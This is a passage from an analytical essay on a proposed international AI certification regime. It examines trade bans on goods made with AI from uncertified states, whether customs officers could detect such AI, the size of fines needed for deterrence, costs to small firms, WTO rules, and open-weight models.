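2. The IAIO checks whether each state has put the standards into law and can enforce them. If so, it certifies the state.
3. Participating states ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states.
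4. They can also stop exporting AI chips, models and other inputs to uncertified states.

States could go further and make enforcing the trade bans a condition of certification. Punishing another country also hurts the country that does it, so each government would normally prefer to leave enforcement to the others. Under this condition, a government that did so would lose its own certificate.

As evidence that such systems work, Trager and colleagues cite the fall in civil aviation accidents from 41 in 1944, when ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain part of this fall. Trager and colleagues also cite the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. The increase shows that outside pressure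 can change national laws, but not that it reduces crime, and they acknowledge that trends in money laundering are hard to measure.

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have adopted such an import ban for AI. Neither the American chip controls nor California's labelling law depends on whether an international body has certified the country where a developer trained its model.

### Could customs officers detect uncertified AI?

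An airliner's registration mark shows which state is responsible for it, but a finished product rarely carries anything comparable for the AI that went into it. What officers could find depends on how the manufacturer used the AI.

If a toy robot contains a model's weights, officers could in principle extract the file and compare its hash with those of approved models. But encryption may prevent them from reading the file. If the manufacturer has compressed or fine-tuned an approved model, officers would need a laboratory to compare the modified version with possible parent models.

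If the robot sends its questions to a model on a foreign server, the device contains no weights to inspect. The manufacturer could connect the robot to a certified model during the inspection and to a different one the next day.

If an engineer used AI to design a robot's arm, the arm usually carries no trace of it. The arm has the same shape and strength whether the engineer used a certified model, an uncertified model or no AI.

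Customs officers would depend on the manufacturer's records, as they do for cotton. But AI is much easier than cotton to use without leaving a record, and it could enter at any stage of production. Suppose a phone has 200 suppliers, each with an independent 1% chance of having used an uncertified model. The chance that at least one did is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. If officials could enforce it perfectly, a ban on goods made "wholly or in part" with such AI would block most such phones. If they could not, enforcement would be arbitrary.

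Trager and colleagues do not settle how broad the ban should be. In one place they mention "relevant AI products", which could mean only products that contain AI or sell access to it. In another, they want any AI used in developing a product to come from a certified jurisdiction. The narrower version is far more practical, because a company that sells access to a model at least knows which model it is running.

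Even then, a model may not have a single country of origin, because a company can train it in one country, fine-tune it in another and run it in a third. Governments could attach the presumption to the developer instead, as the UFLPA does with its list of companies. Another American law presumes forced labour in goods made by North Korean citizens in any country.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose certifying individual AI systems after independent tests of how they perform in use, which would give customers something specific to check. But the scheme is meant to reward good systems in the market rather than keep bad ones out. And because a developer can update a system after the tests, the certifier would have to keep monitoring it.

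### How large the fine has to be

When officials rarely detect cheating, they need a heavy penalty to deter it. Suppose that a company gains 1 unit by cheating, and that officials catch 5% of cheats, take away the gain and impose a fine. The average profit from cheating is:

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × fine

If officials catch 5% of cheats, and a cheat gains 1 unit when not caught, the expected gain from cheating is negative only if the fine exceeds 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 units. A developer that could save $10 million by skipping a required safety test would have to face a fine of more than $190 million. The fine would have to exceed 99 units if officials caught only 1% of cheats, and 1 unit if they caught half.

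Under the UFLPA, an importer can often limit its loss by re-exporting the goods. If an importer caught cheating loses its gain and also pays half that amount for storage and freight, cheating is profitable on average when officials catch fewer than two-thirds of cheats.

Governments cannot stop cheating simply by raising fines. A shell company with no assets will not pay, although officials can demand a deposit in advance. Large fines also hurt honest companies when officials make mistakes. If officials wrongly fine 1% of honest companies 20 units each, honest companies lose 0.2 units on average, a fifth of what a successful cheat gains.

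Certifying whole countries allows a much larger penalty, because when a country loses its certificate, all its AI companies lose their foreign customers. But if the country has 100 equally large companies, the one that cheated bears only 1% of the loss. The threat therefore works mainly by giving governments a reason to inspect and fine their own companies. It also has to be credible, and importing countries may hesitate to cut off a major trading partner over one violation.

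### Objections to mandatory tracing

Tracing burdens small firms most, because much of its cost does not depend on how much they sell. A system that costs $50,000 a year takes 5% of the revenue of a firm with $1 million in sales, but 0.05% of the revenue of one with $100 million. Certifying a whole country could spare its firms from each having to prove their case. Trager and colleagues would reserve licences for large models and data centres, and the IAIO could monitor companies for states that cannot afford their own regulator. These measures address the burden for most AI developers, but they do not help a small furniture exporter that has to document which AI tools its designers used, unless the law puts that duty on the companies that sell the tools.

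The records can also expose trade secrets and show governments who does business with whom. Under the IAIO proposal, national regulators would keep the sensitive data, and the international body would check only whether those regulators do their job. For information it needs itself, the IAIO could follow the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, which lets only a few staff members see intelligence from member states. Trager and colleagues still expect leading AI states to withhold some technical knowledge, even where sharing it would improve the standards. Keeping the data with national regulators also doesn't protect people who fear their own government.

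Exporting countries might challenge an import ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its rules let governments restrict trade to protect life, health or essential security, if the measure is not disguised protectionism. WTO panels weigh the importance of the goal, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think that AI controls based on international standards would probably pass if they are effective. But if customs officers cannot tell which products contain uncertified AI, the ban may do little for safety and still restrict trade. A narrow ban on AI services would be easier to defend than one on every product designed with AI.

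Once a developer in an uncertified state has published an open model's weights, anyone in a certified state can download and run them without importing any goods. A ban could also deprive researchers of these models. Regulators could instead let an approved laboratory test particular open models and certify the exact files, wherever they came from. Companies that sell services would then have to use a certified file or submit their altered version for testing. This would control commercial use, but private users could still run whatever they liked, so it would not stop a determined criminal.

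The hardest cases are states that refuse to take part in certification. Their companies can sell to one another and to any country without a ban, as the makers of Xinjiang tomato paste did when the United States closed its market. Whether a state joins depends partly on which others have already joined. If certification would cost a state's AI companies 5% of their profits, they would lose if the state joined a group of countries that provides 3% of their profits, and gain if the group provides 30%. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest that a small group could start and admit others later. They concede that the departure of a few large markets could also set off a cascade of exits.
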